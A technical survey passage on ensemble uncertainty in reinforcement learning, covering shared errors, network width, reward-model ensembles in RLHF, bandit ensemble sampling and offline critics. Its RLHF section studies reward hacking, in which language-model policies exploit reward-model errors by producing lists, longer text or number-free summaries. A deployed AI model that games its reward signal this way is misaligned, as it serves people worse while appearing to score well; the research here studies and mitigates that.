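Suppose a robot's stopping distance in metres is half the square of its speed in metres per second, and the data end at 2 m/s. Three members fit the data and then continue in straight lines with slopes of 1.9, 2 and 2.1.

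| Speed | True distance | Predictions | Error of the average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2 m | 2, 2, 2 | 0 m | 0 m |
| 4 m/s | 8 m | 5.8, 6, 6.2 | 2 m | 0.16 m |
| 6 m/s | 18 m | 9.6, 10, 10.4 | 8 m | 0.33 m |

Between 4 and 6 m/s, the spread doubles but the error quadruples. More varied slopes would increase the spread, but it would still grow only in proportion to the distance from the data.

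A shared design can also cause errors in regions the data covers. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish errors due to limited data from errors due to a type of model that can't match the environment. The usual Gaussian dynamics models, for example, predict each number in the next state independently of the others. If a robot is equally likely to end up facing east or north, the cosine and sine of its direction are either (1, 0) or (0, 1). A model that draws the two numbers independently can also produce (1, 1), which isn't a valid direction. Every member with this design makes that error, however much data it has.

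Benechehab and colleagues instead used an autoregressive model, which predicts one number at a time, each based on the earlier ones. They report that MOPO performed better on D4RL with a single well-calibrated autoregressive model than with ensembles. Fixing an error that all members share may therefore help more than adding members, although the autoregressive model also differs in other ways, such as having a separate network for each number.

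### One encoder for every member

Members of an ensemble that works from images often share an encoder, the layers that turn an image into features. Suppose the encoder learned from pictures of dry floors and ignores reflections. It then gives every member the same features for a wet floor as for a dry one, so the members all predict good grip on the wet floor and disagree no more than they do on the dry one.

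Vakalis found that all five predictors that used one fixed encoder on the half-cheetah task shared a bias, shrinking the effect of actions on the robot's speed towards zero. The test compared the effects of different actions after five steps, with a score of 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting no effect. A simple readout from the features of the real final images scored about 0.39, so the encoder had kept some of the necessary information. Because of the shared bias, the same readout from the five predictors' simulated outcomes scored between −0.005 and 0.064.

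A bias of this kind can also make the spread small. If an action really adds 1 m/s and five predictors estimate that it adds between 0 and 0.1 m/s, their standard deviation is at most 0.05 m/s. The predictors shared both a design and an encoder, so the test doesn't show which caused the bias.

The latent models in *Biased Dreams* show a related problem. During long simulations, their disagreement fell while their error grew. When the model received real images at every step, its errors stayed small from familiar starting states and shrank from unfamiliar ones. Its predicted rewards were also accurate. The problem therefore arose mainly when the model had to continue from its own predictions.

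The researchers also looked at an ensemble that predicts the half-cheetah's physical state directly. Its predictions from an unfamiliar start became unstable instead of drifting back to familiar behaviour, which makes the error much easier to notice. This comparison relies on plots of selected simulations, and the researchers present it as an observation rather than a firm finding. They suspect that the latent model's design causes the drift, in which case a better measure of disagreement wouldn't be enough to fix it.

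Vakalis's results with five predictors partly supported this account. The predictors' simulated states moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, but the full pattern Vakalis had specified in advance did not appear.

### Wider networks, smaller spread

Making networks wider can reduce their disagreement without making them more accurate. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained groups of ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits and varied only their width. As the width grew, accuracy stayed about the same but disagreement fell, even on pictures of clothing, which a digit classifier can only get wrong. If the members' average error stays the same while their spread falls, they must share more of the error.

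Although the wider networks disagreed less, their disagreement separated clothing from digits slightly better. Widening the networks would still make an agent with a fixed penalty weight less cautious. It can also make the ranking worse. Kirsch cites an earlier study in which wider networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs became clearly worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network works like an ensemble, averaging over many smaller networks. Averages disagree less than the predictions that go into them. If individual predictions vary independently with variance σ², averages of twelve have a variance of σ²/12. Kirsch demonstrated this by combining 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into two groups of twelve. The groups disagreed less about photographs of house numbers than the separate networks did, which made those unfamiliar images harder to detect.

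The explanation is still a hypothesis for a single wide network. Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network and recovered much of the missing disagreement, but the extraction method favoured networks that differed from each other, so some of that disagreement may come from the method.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) derives an exact result for a simpler model, in which each network's hidden layer is random and fixed and only the last layer is trained. Each network has more hidden units than training examples and fits the data perfectly. Under mild conditions, the average of infinitely many such networks is exactly the prediction of one infinitely wide network. The ensemble's variance at an input is therefore the expected squared difference between a finite network's prediction and that of the infinitely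 wide one. It measures how much the prediction would change if the network were larger, whereas the agent needs to know how far the prediction is from the truth.

If the hidden units' outputs are Gaussian, the variance at an input x is

c × v(x)/(D − N − 1),

where D is the number of hidden units, N is the number of training examples, v(x) is the posterior variance of a matching Gaussian process, and c is the same for every input. The spread then ranks inputs correctly by their posterior uncertainty, but its size depends on the width. With 12 training examples, going from 200 to 2,000 hidden units divides the variance by about 10.6, although the data and the posterior variance are the same.

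With other kinds of units, the spread may not be proportional to the posterior variance. In an example with ReLU units and six training points, Dern and colleagues found that the two differed substantially across the range of inputs. They acknowledge that these simplified models can't fully explain how deep networks behave.

Ensemble members don't always converge to the same function as they become wider. Kirsch writes that, in neural tangent kernel theory, infinitely wide networks reach the same function from any random start. But according to the formula of He and colleagues, this happens only if the networks compute the same function before training, such as zero everywhere. Otherwise, each network keeps part of its random starting function, so the members still disagree away from the data.

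### One larger network

If ensembles help mainly by improving the average prediction, one larger network might do as well. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this on image classification in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They measured a prediction's uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. Measured this way, an ensemble's uncertainty splits exactly into the members' average uncertainty and the variance between their predictions, as the variance of the coin flip did in the first section.

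Abe and colleagues trained five-network ensembles using 10 architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Members disagreed more on images from other sources than on familiar ones, but this difference almost disappeared when they compared images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain. Disagreement therefore added little to the networks' own probabilities as a warning that an image was unfamiliar.

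They also compared an ensemble of four networks with a single network four times as wide. The two scored nearly the same overall and tended to improve on a smaller network on the same images. Dern and colleagues found a similar match between ensembles and single networks of equal total size in predicting house prices.

These results carry over only partly to reinforcement learning. An image classifier outputs probabilities, so even a single network provides some measure of uncertainty. An ordinary Q-network outputs one number per action, which includes no measure of uncertainty without an ensemble or a similar method. A dynamics model that predicts variances is closer to a classifier, but its variances are unreliable far from the data.

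### What could reveal a shared error

Krogh and Vedelsby suggested combining different types of model or training the members on different data. A single member that doesn't share the error can change the agent's choice. Suppose a fourth member with another architecture correctly values A at 2 and B at 0. The average for B falls to 3.75 and its standard deviation rises to 2.17. With a penalty weight of 1, A now scores 1.65 and B scores 1.58, so the agent chooses A.

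Adding a member with a different architecture helps only if it is right where the others are wrong, and nothing guarantees that. Abe and colleagues found that ensembles with mixed architectures had no advantage over suitable single networks. Training the members to disagree more has the same weakness, because they may disagree about the wrong inputs.

Training members on different data can help if the data come from different sources. Suppose a second operator used the door every day, whatever the radio message. A member trained only on the second operator's log would value the door at 0.61, while one trained only on the first operator's log would value it at 0.9. This disagreement would reveal that something is missing. Pooling the logs and resampling them would hide most of the disagreement, because every member would learn from a similar mixture.

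In *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Clark, Chung and colleagues (2022) trained dynamics models on data from five policies at a time and penalized differences between each model's losses on the five. On three simulated robots, the models predicted data from new policies better, both on average and in the worst case. Agents trained in these models had the highest returns on six of nine datasets.

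But better predictions did not reliably lead to higher returns. Clark and colleagues also tried starting simulations from states in datasets the models had not trained on, and no setting produced a good policy. Varied data can therefore make a model more accurate without making it safe to use far from those data.

A penalty for distance from the data doesn't depend on disagreement, so it could rule out B if B is unlike anything in the log. It would also detect the braking error at 6 m/s, but not the error about the door, because the log contains many trips through that door. It would miss the wet floor too if it measured distance in the encoder's features. A distance penalty also discourages actions whose outcomes the model predicts correctly. In Vakalis's tests, adding distance to disagreement didn't reliably improve the ranking of errors.

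Agreement far from the data is often justified, because networks generalize correctly to many new inputs. Shared errors can also be harmless. If every action is overvalued by 5, for instance, the best action still has the highest prediction. But an agent that selects the highest prediction can choose badly even when the members are right about most actions. Suppose the members agree about 10,000 unfamiliar actions. They correctly value 9,900 of them at 2 or less, but value the other 100 at 5 when those are worth 0. Although the members are right about 99% of the actions, an agent choosing among them will pick one of the 100 that are worth 0.

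The outcome depends on how many of the actions the ensemble rates highest are good, and on how bad the others are. If another 100 actions are truly worth 5, half of the top-rated actions are good, and choosing among them yields 2.5 on average, which is still better than a safe action worth 2. If the mistaken actions are worth −10 instead of 0, the average falls to −2.5. The ensemble's predictions are the same in both cases, so the designer needs a real trial or other evidence to tell them apart.

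## Do ensembles of reward models stop a policy from exploiting errors?

The ensembles discussed so far have mostly estimated dynamics or values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models, the reward itself is an estimate. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a network called a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The language model is the policy, and it is trained to produce responses that score higher.

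The reward model's scores can keep rising while the policy's responses get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated text among the typical results. The policy exploits errors in the reward model much as an offline agent exploits errors in a dynamics model. An ensemble of reward models might prevent this if their scores are combined cautiously, provided the policy can't find responses that all the members overrate.

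### Combining the scores

Reward models usually assume that the probability of people preferring one response to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first response's score minus the second's. A difference of 1 means a probability of 73%. Adding any constant to a model's scores for a prompt does not change its predictions. If one ensemble member scores two responses 1 and 0 and another scores them 6 and 5, they predict the same preference, yet their scores for the first response are 5 apart. The minimum and the spread of the members' scores would then be meaningless. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent these arbitrary shifts with a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

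*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the reward models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In the next table, one of the five reward models overrates response A.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
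| B | 2.5 from all five | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A policy trained to maximize the mean learns to produce A, while both cautious rules rank B higher. The variance rule scores A below every member's estimate because one score far above the others raises the variance as much as one equally far below them would.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one cautious reward,

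−β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is a member's score. It approaches the mean when β is large and the minimum when β is small. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For response A with β = 1, the formula gives 2.2, so the variance rule is a poor approximation there. Five members also provide a poor estimate of the variance itself, with a typical relative error of 71% even for independent Gaussian draws. The derivation doesn't say whether the members' spread reflects their real errors, and Hahami and colleagues note that the penalty helps only if it does.

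### A test with a gold model

Coste and colleagues needed far more judgements than people could provide, so they replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained much smaller reward models, most with 44 million parameters, on those labels. In one version of the experiment, they deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human raters. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained network and used the same data, differing only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. The researchers treated the gold model's score for the final responses as their true quality.

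The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500, the ensembles reached final gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and up to about 75% higher when some labels were wrong. These percentages depend on which score counts as zero. Overoptimization did not occur with either cautious rule, but it did occur with the mean when some labels were wrong.

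Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO, which trains the policy itself. The cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the original language model's output probabilities. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and caused no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization took a weight of 0.2, which lowered the policy's final score.

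The members' disagreement during training helps explain this. With the wrong labels included, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximized the mean, but only by about 20% when it maximized the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The variance penalty kept the policy away from responses that only some members overrated.

The design can't reveal errors in the gold model. If the gold model overrates long answers, the smaller models can learn to do the same from its labels, and the experiment will count longer answers as better. The results therefore show only that an ensemble can prevent a policy from exploiting errors that small models make when copying a larger one. Reward models trained on human preferences may make other errors.

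### Lists and missing numbers

Eisenstein and colleagues used comparisons made by people for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. In a third task, the reward model predicted whether a source document supported a summary. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

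On familiar comparisons in the first two tasks, these reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often, so they were more likely to overrate the same responses.

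Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds were therefore the most robust. In best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models, these ensembles chose Reddit summaries by mean score, and 90% of their choices beat the original policy's summaries. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for single models. Replacing the mean with a more cautious rule usually made little difference.

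These comparisons used a larger reward model as the judge. During RLHF, its scores sometimes fell while the policy's training objective improved. This happened most with single reward models. With ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds, it happened only at the smallest reward model size. However, the larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it could share the ensemble's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also compared responses using PaLM 2, a large language model that wasn't trained on that data, and found more reward hacking.

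Whole ensembles shared some errors. In the assistant data, about 8% of responses were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred responses than among rejected ones. After RLHF with the ensemble of all five reward models, about half of the policy's answers were lists. The same happened with three of the five models on their own. Summaries of Reddit posts also doubled in length.

When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries without numbers. For example, "a fire damaged several homes" has fewer details that could be wrong than "a fire damaged 14 homes on Tuesday", but it is also less informative. This happened whether the policy was trained against any single member or the whole ensemble.

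Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that RLHF moves the policy's responses far from the comparisons in the data, into a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Their analysis of these habits used the ensemble's mean score, so it leaves open whether using the minimum score would have limited the lists, since only three of the five members led to so many lists on their own. In the factual summaries, a cautious rule would have had less disagreement to use, because every member encouraged the same habit.

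### Why both results can be right

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) separates the errors that reward models share from those specific to each model, much as Krogh and Vedelsby's formula does for predictions in general. If J models share an error with variance C and each also makes an independent error with variance U, the error of their average score has variance C + U/J, while the expected variance between their scores is U(J − 1)/J.

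They also bound how much the winner of a best-of-K selection is overrated on average, assuming the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Apart from any constant offset, the bound is √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the error in the average score. The next table applies these formulas to five models, each with a total error variance of 1.

| Shared part of the error variance | Variance of the average's error | Variance between models | Limit on overrating, best of 64 |
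|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.23 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.08 | 2.77 |

For a single model, the limit is 2.88. An ensemble therefore helps a great deal when the errors are mostly individual and very little when they are mostly shared. Choosing from more responses also offsets the benefit. In the middle row, the limit rises to 3.36 for the best of 12,500 responses, which is higher than the 2.88 for a single model with 64 responses.

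Neither of the 2023 experiments measured these proportions, but their designs make different results likely. In the gold-model experiment, Coste and colleagues counted only departures from the gold model as errors, and wrong labels caused many disagreements among their small reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues looked directly for habits that all members might encourage. They also trained roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues followed most PPO runs for 3,000 steps. Longer optimization gives a policy more chances to find shared errors. "Practically eliminates" and "reduces but doesn't eliminate" can therefore both accurately describe what the two groups measured.

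As with other ensembles, the members' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab prove that finding such an error requires outside evidence or further assumptions. If the evidence comes from a noisy outside judge, the judge's own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. Using two judges with independent errors solves this problem. Their errors are more plausibly independent if the judges work differently, such as an exact checking program and a separate language model.

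### Calibration and policies in 2026

A better estimate of uncertainty might still help against errors that aren't shared by every possible reward model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways to estimate uncertainty under the same conditions. Two were ensembles, one with several small output networks on top of a shared language model and the other with several sets of extra weights inside it. The remaining two were dropout and a Bayesian linear output layer.

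Each method gives a range of plausible scores for a response. A comparison counts as confident when the two responses' ranges don't overlap, such as 1.5 to 2.5 and 0.7 to 1.3. The main measure rewards confident correct choices and penalizes confident wrong ones. *RewardUQ* also measured calibration by checking whether the predicted probabilities matched people's choices. For example, when the predicted probability that people would prefer the first response was 70%, they should have preferred it in about 70% of cases.

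The Bayesian layer had the best score in most settings, but the ensemble of output networks beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons. The two methods that keep the language model fixed did considerably better when that model had already been trained to judge responses. In the detailed calibration comparison, which used two model sizes, the four methods performed similarly. Overall, the starting model and its size mattered more than the method.

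*RewardUQ* deliberately trained no policies, so it can't show whether better calibration leads to better responses. Its test comparisons also came from a fixed benchmark rather than from a policy that had searched for high scores. For dynamics models, Lu and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates could become worse at ranking errors after such a search.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tested policies on small grids and simulated robots instead of language models. The agent divides the average value from five Q-functions by 1 plus a weighted sum of two standard deviations, one across the Q-functions and one across three simulated human raters. On a 10-by-10 grid with three harmful traps that looked rewarding, the agent visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 times for DQN.

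The test favoured this method because one simulated rater gave highly variable rewards at the traps, so disagreement appeared exactly where the reward was wrong. In a smaller test, discounting by both kinds of disagreement reduced trap visits from 16.2 to about 0, while discounting by the Q-functions' disagreement alone left 4. Estimating both kinds without discounting left 13.5, so the agent had to act on the uncertainty to benefit from it. Discounting by both still gave a negative true return of −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the ordinary agent. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true returns, but the returns in the same table, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

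Dividing by uncertainty would also make rankings depend on an arbitrary offset when a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Suppose response A scores 4 with a divisor of 2, and response B scores 3 with a divisor of 1. The discounted scores are 2 and 3, so B wins. Subtracting 10 from both original scores leaves the predicted preference unchanged, but the discounted scores become −3 and −7, so A wins despite its greater uncertainty. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty avoids this problem.

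*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) links calibration more directly to language-model training. It uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of an uncertainty range from errors on held-out data. The policy learns with GRPO, which scores several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The method uses the uncertainty of each response's score to adjust how strongly that response affects training. Across three preference datasets, the paper reports better calibration, less reward hacking and better final responses than standard GRPO and methods that ignore uncertainty.

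This is evidence that better calibration and better policies can occur together. But the method changes both the uncertainty estimate and the way the policy learns from it, so a comparison with standard GRPO can't show that calibration caused the improvement. A more direct test would keep the reweighting the same and change only the estimate's calibration.

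## How many members are needed, and can anything cheaper replace them?

Most of the ensembles described so far have 3 to 20 members. Each extra member takes more memory and computation, and its effect depends on how the agent uses the ensemble. An exploring agent needs enough members that some give optimistic value estimates for the best action. A cautious agent that acts on the lowest estimate becomes more pessimistic with each added member.

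### Ensemble sampling in bandits

The number of members needed is easiest to analyse in a linear bandit, where an action affects only the immediate reward. Each action is a vector x of d numbers, and its expected reward is θᵀx for an unknown vector θ. In ensemble sampling, which Lu and Van Roy proposed in 2017, the agent keeps m estimates of θ, each with its own random starting vector and its own noise on the rewards, as in RLSVI. In every round, the agent picks one estimate at random and takes the action with the highest expected reward under that estimate.

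Thompson sampling draws new noise in each round, but the noise in an ensemble persists, so it influences which actions the agent takes and therefore which data all the members learn from. This feedback makes the method hard to analyse. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) reports that Lu and Van Roy's proof is incorrect and that a 2022 bound by Qin and colleagues holds only on average over a prior. Both results also require at least as many members as there are rounds, so neither would justify using a small ensemble.

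*Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) gave a guarantee for a much smaller ensemble, but for a modified algorithm that flips a coin to decide whether to add or subtract the chosen member's noise. Lee and Oh improved the regret in 2024 with an ensemble whose size grows with the number of actions, k. Janz and colleagues then achieved the better regret without the coin flip or an ensemble size that depends on k. Hwang and Oh reduced the ensemble size again in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (2026).

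The example column of the next table uses d = 10, k = 100 and T = 10,000 rounds, with natural logarithms and no constants.

| Result | Members grow as | Example | Regret grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Van Roy (incorrect proof) | √k T | 100,000 | d^1.5 √T |
| Qin and colleagues (average over a prior) | dT | 100,000 | √(dT) |
| *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* | d log T | 92 | d^2.5 √T |
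| Lee and Oh (finitely many actions) | k log T | 921 | d^1.5 √T |
| Janz and colleagues | d log T | 92 | d^1.5 √T |
| Hwang and Oh | d log d + d log log T | 45 | d^1.5 √T |

In general, the number of members must grow with d. Suppose a robot can move in any direction on a plane and earns more the closer it keeps to a hidden heading. Its ensemble has a single member, which initially points east. The robot moves east, and both the reward and the added noise change its estimate only along the east–west line, so it never moves north, however long it runs. Similarly, m members can explore at most m dimensions. Janz and colleagues prove that when m is at most d/2 and every direction is a possible action, there is a reward vector for which the agent, with probability at least one half, loses at least a quarter of the best possible reward at every step.

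Their upper bound requires at least a tenth of the members to be sufficiently optimistic in every direction and every round. For one fixed direction, their formula gives 469 members for 10,000 rounds and 495 for a million (with a 1% chance of failure and their recommended regularization). Most of the required members are needed to cover all directions at once, on a grid that must get finer as T grows. Hwang and Oh avoid the finer grid by redrawing all the noise whenever the data about some direction have doubled. With d = 10, this happens fewer than 40 times in 10,000 rounds. Redrawing takes little computation in linear regression, but a deep agent would have to retrain its members.

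These results describe how the required number of members grows, but they are a poor guide to the number itself. Janz and colleagues' full theorem requires 2,000 × d × log(T/δ) members, where δ sets the chance of failure. For ten dimensions (d = 10), 10,000 rounds (T = 10,000) and δ = 0.01, that is about 276,000 members. None of the results covers states or deep networks.

### When N sets the caution

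Janz and colleagues mention that an agent could also follow the most optimistic member in every round, but that the resulting bonus grows only with √log m for an ensemble of m members. The penalty grows equally slowly for an offline agent that follows the most pessimistic member.

SAC-N is such an agent. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, took a standard actor-critic algorithm that uses the lower of two critics and raised the number of critics to N. Suppose the critics' estimates for an action are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. On average, one draw in N falls below μ − xσ when the Gaussian's tail beyond x has probability 1/N. This tail shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2), so the minimum lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations below the mean when N is large. An and colleagues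 use a closer approximation,

expected minimum ≈ μ − Φ⁻¹((N − π/8)/(N − π/4 + 1)) σ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The next table shows the effect on an action with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Its last column gives the typical error of a standard deviation estimated from N draws.

| Critics | Minimum below the mean | Expected minimum | Error in estimated σ |
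|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 8.9 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 6.9 | 23% |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 5.5 | 10% |
| 500 | 3.04σ | 3.9 | 3% |

If the alternative is a guaranteed return of 6, an agent with ten critics usually takes the action and one with 50 usually rejects it, even though the data are the same. Adding critics to measure the spread better therefore also makes the agent more cautious. Going from ten critics to 500 roughly doubles the penalty. An agent that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation could get the same increase by changing that multiple.

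SAC-N outperformed CQL, the previous leading method, on various D4RL tasks, but it needed 500 critics to learn stably on one hopper dataset. Correlated errors may be part of the reason. If the critics' errors have a correlation of ρ, the penalty from taking their minimum is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because taking the minimum doesn't correct an error they all share. With ρ = 0.9, 500 critics give a penalty of 0.96σ, less than four independent critics would give.

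Training on a shared target can also make critics nearly identical. In *DNS* (2022), Sheikh, Frisbee and Phielipp examined REDQ, an online algorithm that trains ten critics on one target. The critics' values became almost the same after about fifteen training steps, long before the agent could have learned the true values. Their method, DNS, updates only a few critics at each step and favours sets of critics whose values differ. It matched REDQ's returns with less than half the computation. REDQ uses its critics mainly to limit overestimation, so this result doesn't show that a few critics would be enough to measure uncertainty.

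### Disagreement by design

An and colleagues attributed SAC-N's need for many critics to similarity between the critics' slopes. Suppose an action consists of a speed and a steering angle, and two critics both value a recorded action at 5. If both estimates rise by 1 for each unit of extra speed, both critics predict 5.5 when the speed increases by half a unit. The minimum also rises to 5.5, which pushes the policy towards a speed that isn't in the data. If the slopes are instead 1 and −1, the critics predict 5.5 and 4.5, and the lower minimum discourages the change.

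For a small step of length k in direction w, the variance of the critics' predictions is approximately

k² wᵀCw,

where C is the covariance matrix of their gradients with respect to the action. If the gradients are nearly parallel, the variance is small in some direction, and the minimum barely penalizes actions there. The ideal remedy would increase the smallest eigenvalue of C, which is the variance in the least-penalized direction. This takes too much computation during training, so An and colleagues increase the sum of the eigenvalues instead. For gradients of length 1, this sum equals 1 − ‖ḡ‖², where ḡ is the average gradient. Their algorithm, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), therefore adds a term to the critics' loss that penalizes similar gradients at recorded actions.

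The sum can be large even when one direction has no penalty. In the example with opposite slopes, ḡ is zero and the sum has its maximum value of 1, yet both critics have the same slope for steering. Adding two critics with opposite slopes for steering would fix this. Even with this imperfect substitute, EDAC needed no more than 50 critics on the hopper tasks, where SAC-N needed 200 to 500.

Disagreement that training creates on purpose is weaker evidence about the data. If the log contains many similar actions at slightly different speeds, critics with opposite slopes would fit some of those actions badly, so the TD loss counteracts the diversity term, but it does so very little if the log contains no similar actions. The disagreement therefore still depends on which actions the data cover, as it does with prior functions, but its size also depends on the diversity term's weight, which the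 designer tunes.

Like dropout, EDAC fails the duplication test. It averages both the TD loss and the diversity term over the dataset, so the critics would disagree by the same amount if every transition appeared a thousand times. Their spread is better understood as a deliberate penalty for leaving the data than as a measure of the critics' error.

### Four networks or 64

In MSG, the offline method with independent targets, the penalty weight is separate from the number of critics, so its results better show what extra members contribute apart from extra caution. Going from 4 critics to 64 raised the score from 46.8 to 72.6 on one large antmaze dataset and from 58.2 to 71.4 on the other. In the medium mazes, scores rose from 83 to about 89. The smaller ensemble was also more sensitive to its settings. On the walking and running tasks, 64 critics did no better than 4, which Ghasemipour and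 colleagues attribute to the narrower range of behaviour in the data.

They also tested three designs in which members share weights. A multi-head network shares everything except the last layer. A multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) network takes N copies of the input side by side and returns N predictions, so members can use different paths through the same layers. In a batch ensemble, members share each layer's main weights, but each member rescales the layer's inputs and outputs by its own factors. The next table gives training speed relative to a single network.

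| Design | 4 members | 64 members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Batch ensemble | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| MIMO | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Multi-head | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Training time grew more slowly than the number of separate networks, because a GPU can train many small networks in parallel. The other designs were faster and were competitive on the walking and running tasks, where batch ensembles did best. These designs failed on the antmaze tasks with most settings, whether they had 4 members or 64.

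The *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* is more optimistic. It claims that its design can measure uncertainty as well as an ensemble, with little more computation than a single network. Member k's weight matrix is

W_k = W ∘ (v_k s_kᵀ),

where W is the shared matrix, v_k and s_k are the member's own vectors, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. Ten separate layers with 256 inputs and 256 outputs have 655,360 weights, whereas ten rank-one members need only 70,656. The vectors start with random signs, which makes the members differ without an extra diversity term.

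On 15 walking and running datasets, the method averaged 83.6, compared with 71.2 for EDAC with ten critics. On one hopper dataset, it trained almost six times as fast as PBRL, another ensemble method. But the method also updates its policy half as often as its critics and encourages the policy to choose recorded actions, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the architecture.

Apart from a bias term, multiplying by W_k is the same calculation as in the batch ensembles that Ghasemipour and colleagues tested. The two methods' results don't conflict, because the rank-one benchmarks leave out antmaze and include only tasks where MSG did no better with 64 members than with 4. Those benchmarks therefore can't show whether a rank-one design can replace a large ensemble.

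Sharing weights also limits how the members' predictions can differ. If an entry of W is zero, it is zero in every W_k, so no member can use that connection. A shared layer that filters out reflections on a wet floor would cause errors in all the members, as a shared encoder would.

### One network with a random input

An epistemic neural network takes a random vector z along with the state and action, and each value of z gives a different Q-function. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* notes that an ordinary ensemble is the special case in which z is a number that selects one of N members. That paper replaces separate critics with an epinet, a small network that combines z with the features of a larger one. A hypermodel turns z into the weights of another network. With either design, one trained system can produce any number of Q-functions.

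Training has to make the Q-functions depend on z. If every z has the same TD target, the network can minimize its loss by ignoring z, and all the Q-functions become identical. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* says that its loss permits this and suggests preventing it with early stopping, a prior or an entropy constraint. Drawing more values of z also doesn't add variety that the network lacks. If the output is linear in a z with eight numbers, every draw is a common baseline plus a weighted sum of the same eight functions. The agent can then miss directions, just as a bandit agent with too few members can.

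The case for these networks rests on joint predictions, which concern several inputs together. Suppose a robot gives each of ten doors a 50% chance of being unlocked. If the first door doesn't open, the robot should try another if the locks are independent, but give up if one switch controls all ten. A method that gives only a separate probability for each door can't distinguish these cases. An ensemble can represent the single switch by having some members predict that all ten doors are unlocked and the rest predict that all ten are locked. An epistemic neural network can represent the same belief if the agent keeps z fixed while it evaluates all ten doors. A substitute that can't represent this dependence between doors may explore worse than an ensemble, even if it matches the ensemble on tests that score one input at a time.

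### One model that knows its own error

A dynamics model that predicts a variance doesn't provide this kind of joint prediction about unknown rules, because it draws new noise at every step. But a cautious offline agent may need only a good estimate of the error at each step. Benechehab and colleagues argue that one well-calibrated autoregressive model, which predicts the next state one number at a time, can provide this estimate.

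They tested this with MOPO on four datasets for the one-legged hopper. The table gives normalized scores, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Autoregressive model | Ordinary single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.3 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Medium | 67.0 | 33.1 | 14.1 |
| Mixed | 70.6 | 33.2 | 29.0 |
| Medium-expert | 64.2 | not run | 32.1 |

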